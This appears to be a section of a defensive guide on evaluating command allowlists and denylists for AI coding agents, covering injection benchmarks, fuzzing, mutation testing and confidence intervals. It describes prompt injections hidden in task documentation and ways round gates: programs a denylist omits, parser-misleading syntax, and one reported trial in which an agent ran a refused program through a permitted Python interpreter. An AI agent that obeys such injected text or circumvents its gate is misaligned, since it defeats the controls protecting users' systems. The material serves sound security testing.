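*HarnessSecurity-Bench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested six coding agents by hiding attacks in the materials for 23 ordinary programming tasks. For example, some documentation presented an unauthorized program as a required validation step. The study compared results with each protection on and off, using the same model, GLM-5.2, for all six agents. It checked separately whether the attack took effect and whether the agent did its legitimate work.

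| Protection | Attack checks that succeeded, off → on | Legitimate checks passed, off → on |
|---|---|---|
| Command allowlist | 98.1% → 50.0% | 99.2% → 97.7% |
| Command denylist | 41.7% → 1.3% | 94.6% → 99.8% |

Both protections helped a lot and did little or no harm to the agent's work. The denylist even improved it, partly because some attacks had put secret key material into reports the agent was supposed to produce.

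The two rows don't show that denylists are better, because they come from different tasks and the attacks on the denylist used particular operations, such as deleting a database table or copying a signing key. An attacker who knows the list can look for a program that it omits, and Chen and Lin found that most lists omit many. The average also leaves out Codex and gptme, another open-source agent, because their built-in denylists can't be switched off. With gptme's list active, 40% of the attack checks still succeeded, about the same as for the other agents without a denylist.

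With the allowlist on, Zhu and colleagues' attacks passed 18.3% of the checks for Qwen Code and 80.0% for Codex. Li's syntax tests reversed the order, with Qwen Code allowing 54.6% and Codex 3.0%. A product can do well on one and badly on the other because Zhu and colleagues' attacks depend on persuading the agent to take an extra step, while Li's syntax cases depend on misleading a parser. Each product's allowlist result also rests on only two tasks, repeated ten times per setting.

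In one trial, Qwen Code's gate refused the unauthorized program, and the agent then ran it through a Python interpreter that the allowlist permitted. In another, the agent completed the same task without the unauthorized program. A test that stopped at the first refusal would have recorded both trials as successes for the gate. Zhu and colleagues avoid this by checking files, databases and the receiving servers' records after the agent has finished, rather than relying on the agent's report or a single verdict.

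### Collecting test commands

Published advisories are the easiest place to start. Every agent in Li's study allowed at least two of the 33 active attacks drawn from them, so developers should test their gates against faults reported in other products as well as their own. They should permanently keep the test for each fault they fix, since a later change can bring the fault back.

A *grammar-based generator* can find faults that nobody has reported. It builds commands from the rules of the shell language, so it can combine constructs that a person might not think to combine. *ShellFuzzer* (Felici, Pozzi and Furia, 2024) describes one made for testing shells themselves. One part writes valid scripts, a second uses a grammar with deliberate errors, and a third writes valid scripts and then damages them. Each script's validity is known when it is generated, so testers can tell whether the shell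 should accept it. The generator found eight previously unknown bugs in mksh, a POSIX shell, and the maintainers confirmed seven.

Testers of a command gate can run the valid scripts through the five steps above. They can use the damaged scripts to check whether the gate fails closed, but should count these separately because most have no effect when run. Felici and colleagues left commands such as `rm` out of their grammars because a generated script could delete the test system. Testers of a gate can instead generate a prohibited but harmless action, such as creating an empty marker file. If the file appears after the gate returns *allow*, the test has found a violation.

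Felici and colleagues also describe *metamorphic testing*, in which a tester runs equivalent versions of a program and checks that they behave alike. This suits canonical forms particularly well. For example, `grep -rn "TODO" src` should get the same verdict whether `TODO` has single quotes, double quotes or none. The tester doesn't need to know which verdict is right, because any difference reveals a fault.

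Generators based on shell grammar won't find most problems with program options. To find those, someone has to read the manual of each allowed program and write a test for every option or extra operand that can write a file or start another program. Li's 55 program cases came from manuals this way. The list of tests is short for a small allowlist and grows with each program added.

The harmless commands should come from real work. Li took 60 recordings of agents working on 24 software projects, containing 1,457 shell commands, and replayed them in each project's original container image. Exit codes matched the recording in 97.3% of the steps where Li could compare them, and printed output matched in 80.8% of all steps. Once a replay differs from the recording, later commands may run on different files, so Li also reported results for only the steps before the first difference.

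Some recorded commands don't work as tests on their own. From a separate list of 184 apparently harmless commands, Li removed 20 fragments that relied on missing variables and three commands with options that exist only on macOS. Developers should make such exclusions before looking at the gate's verdicts, because afterwards they may be tempted to call an awkward case invalid. Li fixed the plan and predictions for the replay study in advance. The prediction that ShellPlan's output would always match Bash's turned out to be false.

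### Checking the test system

The equipment can fail too, often in ways that produce believable numbers. Jing reports several examples.

In one round, a harmful action seemed to get past the gate, and two of the 61 cases in a table had wrong verdicts, though all 61 had been correct before. The gate hadn't changed, but an earlier run had altered the disk image, and restoring the image fixed both problems. Resetting only the project folder may therefore not be enough if a command can change anything outside it.

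One test command was meant to empty the results log, and another to add a forged entry to it. When the gate was off, both succeeded, and 47 earlier results disappeared. The log should be stored where test commands can't write to it.

The text around a command can distort the false-positive rate. Jing's generator put each command inside a script with comments and other standard lines, and the gate returned *ask* for those lines. None of the 532 *ask* verdicts concerned a real action. Under a strict setting, the gate blocked all eight harmless scripts. After Jing removed the surrounding lines, the strict setting blocked no harmless scripts and still stopped the same 57 others. Testers should give the gate exactly the text it would receive in the finished product.

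A test can also be incapable of failing. One of Jing's rules compared the files a command used with its declared list of files, but a program had generated that list from the command itself, so the two always matched.

Deliberately breaking the gate, known as *mutation testing*, helps find gaps in the test suite. If a change makes no test fail, the suite doesn't test that rule. Jing broke the gate in 50 ways, and the suite missed four of them. Three pointed to missing test cases. The fourth depended on which files were on the disk, and deleting a single test file raised the share of changes caught from 92% to 94%. Comparing only verdicts was also too weak, because six changes altered the gate's stated reasons without changing a verdict. Jing caught five of those by testing the reasons as well. The reasons matter because a model that gets the wrong reason for a refusal may try the wrong repair.

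### Three results to report together

A report on a gate should give its miss rate, the share of harmless commands it stops, and how faithfully it reproduces the shell's output, because a bad gate can score well on any one of these. Cline's standard check stopped none of Li's 161 harmless commands, but it allowed 219 of the 316 commands that did more than read. Mistral Vibe allowed only two of those 316 but stopped 28 of the harmless commands.

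*Fidelity*, the third measure, matters when a gate rewrites a command or runs it without a shell. The tester runs the command through the gate and in a real shell, from the same starting state, and compares the exit code, normal output and error messages. The tester should count exact matches, harmless differences, clear refusals and wrong results separately. In two of 160 development commands, for instance, ShellPlan and Bash printed the same search results in a different order because the search program works on several files at once.

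The report should also list the versions of the gate, its parser, the shell and the programs, since changing any of them can alter the results. Bash 5.3, released in July 2025, added a new form of embedded command, according to ADMIN Magazine's *Bash 5.3 Now Available* (2025). A gate that matched Bash 5.2 perfectly may not recognize the new form. Zhu and colleagues recommend repeating tests after permissions change or an agent's tools are connected differently. The checker is fast enough for developers to run the static suites on every change and keep the live trials for new releases.

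### How much zero failures can prove

In Li's main test with live models, none of 90 attacks succeeded against ShellPlan. If each attack had the same chance $p$ of success and the trials were independent, the chance of seeing no successes would be:

$$(1-p)^{90}$$

With a true rate of 1%, this is 40%, so a clean result would be unsurprising. With a rate of 4%, it is still about 2.5%. Li gives a 95% confidence interval from 0% to 4.1%. When there are no failures in $n$ trials, the upper end of this kind of interval (a Wilson interval) is:

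$$\frac{1.96^2}{n + 1.96^2}$$

| Trials without a failure | Upper end of the interval |
|---|---|
| 21 | 15.5% |
| 90 | 4.1% |
| 250 | 1.5% |
| 3,840 | 0.1% |

The first row shows the size of the GuardFall test that Continue passed. A tool with a substantial failure rate could still get a perfect score on a test of that size, so Li's later findings don't contradict Continue's result.

The more familiar formula, based on a normal distribution, gives the interval as the observed rate $\hat{p}$ plus or minus $1.96\sqrt{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})/n}$. It is useless here because the interval has no width when the observed rate is zero, which would imply that 90 trials had proved the gate perfect. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against this formula for small tests of language models and recommends other intervals, including Bayesian ones.

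It also warns that test results are often correlated, which is a problem for the 90 trials. They consist of nine attack tasks, each attempted by ten models. If a gate handles one task well, it will probably do so whichever model makes the attempt. With $m$ trials per task and a correlation of $\rho$ between them, the test is worth roughly this many independent trials:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

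A correlation of 0.1 makes the 90 trials equivalent to about 47 independent ones and raises the upper end of the interval to 7.5%. If all ten models always got the same result on a task, there would be only nine independent trials, and the upper end would be 30%. Since no attack succeeded, a tester can't estimate the real correlation from the data. To narrow the interval, a tester should add new kinds of attack before adding more models.

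Even a narrow interval applies only to attacks like those in the test. A real attacker doesn't pick commands at random and can try again after a failure. If each independent attempt had a 1% chance of success, an attacker who made 100 attempts would succeed at least once 63% of the time. Once an attacker finds a command that the gate reliably misparses, it will keep working until somebody fixes the fault.
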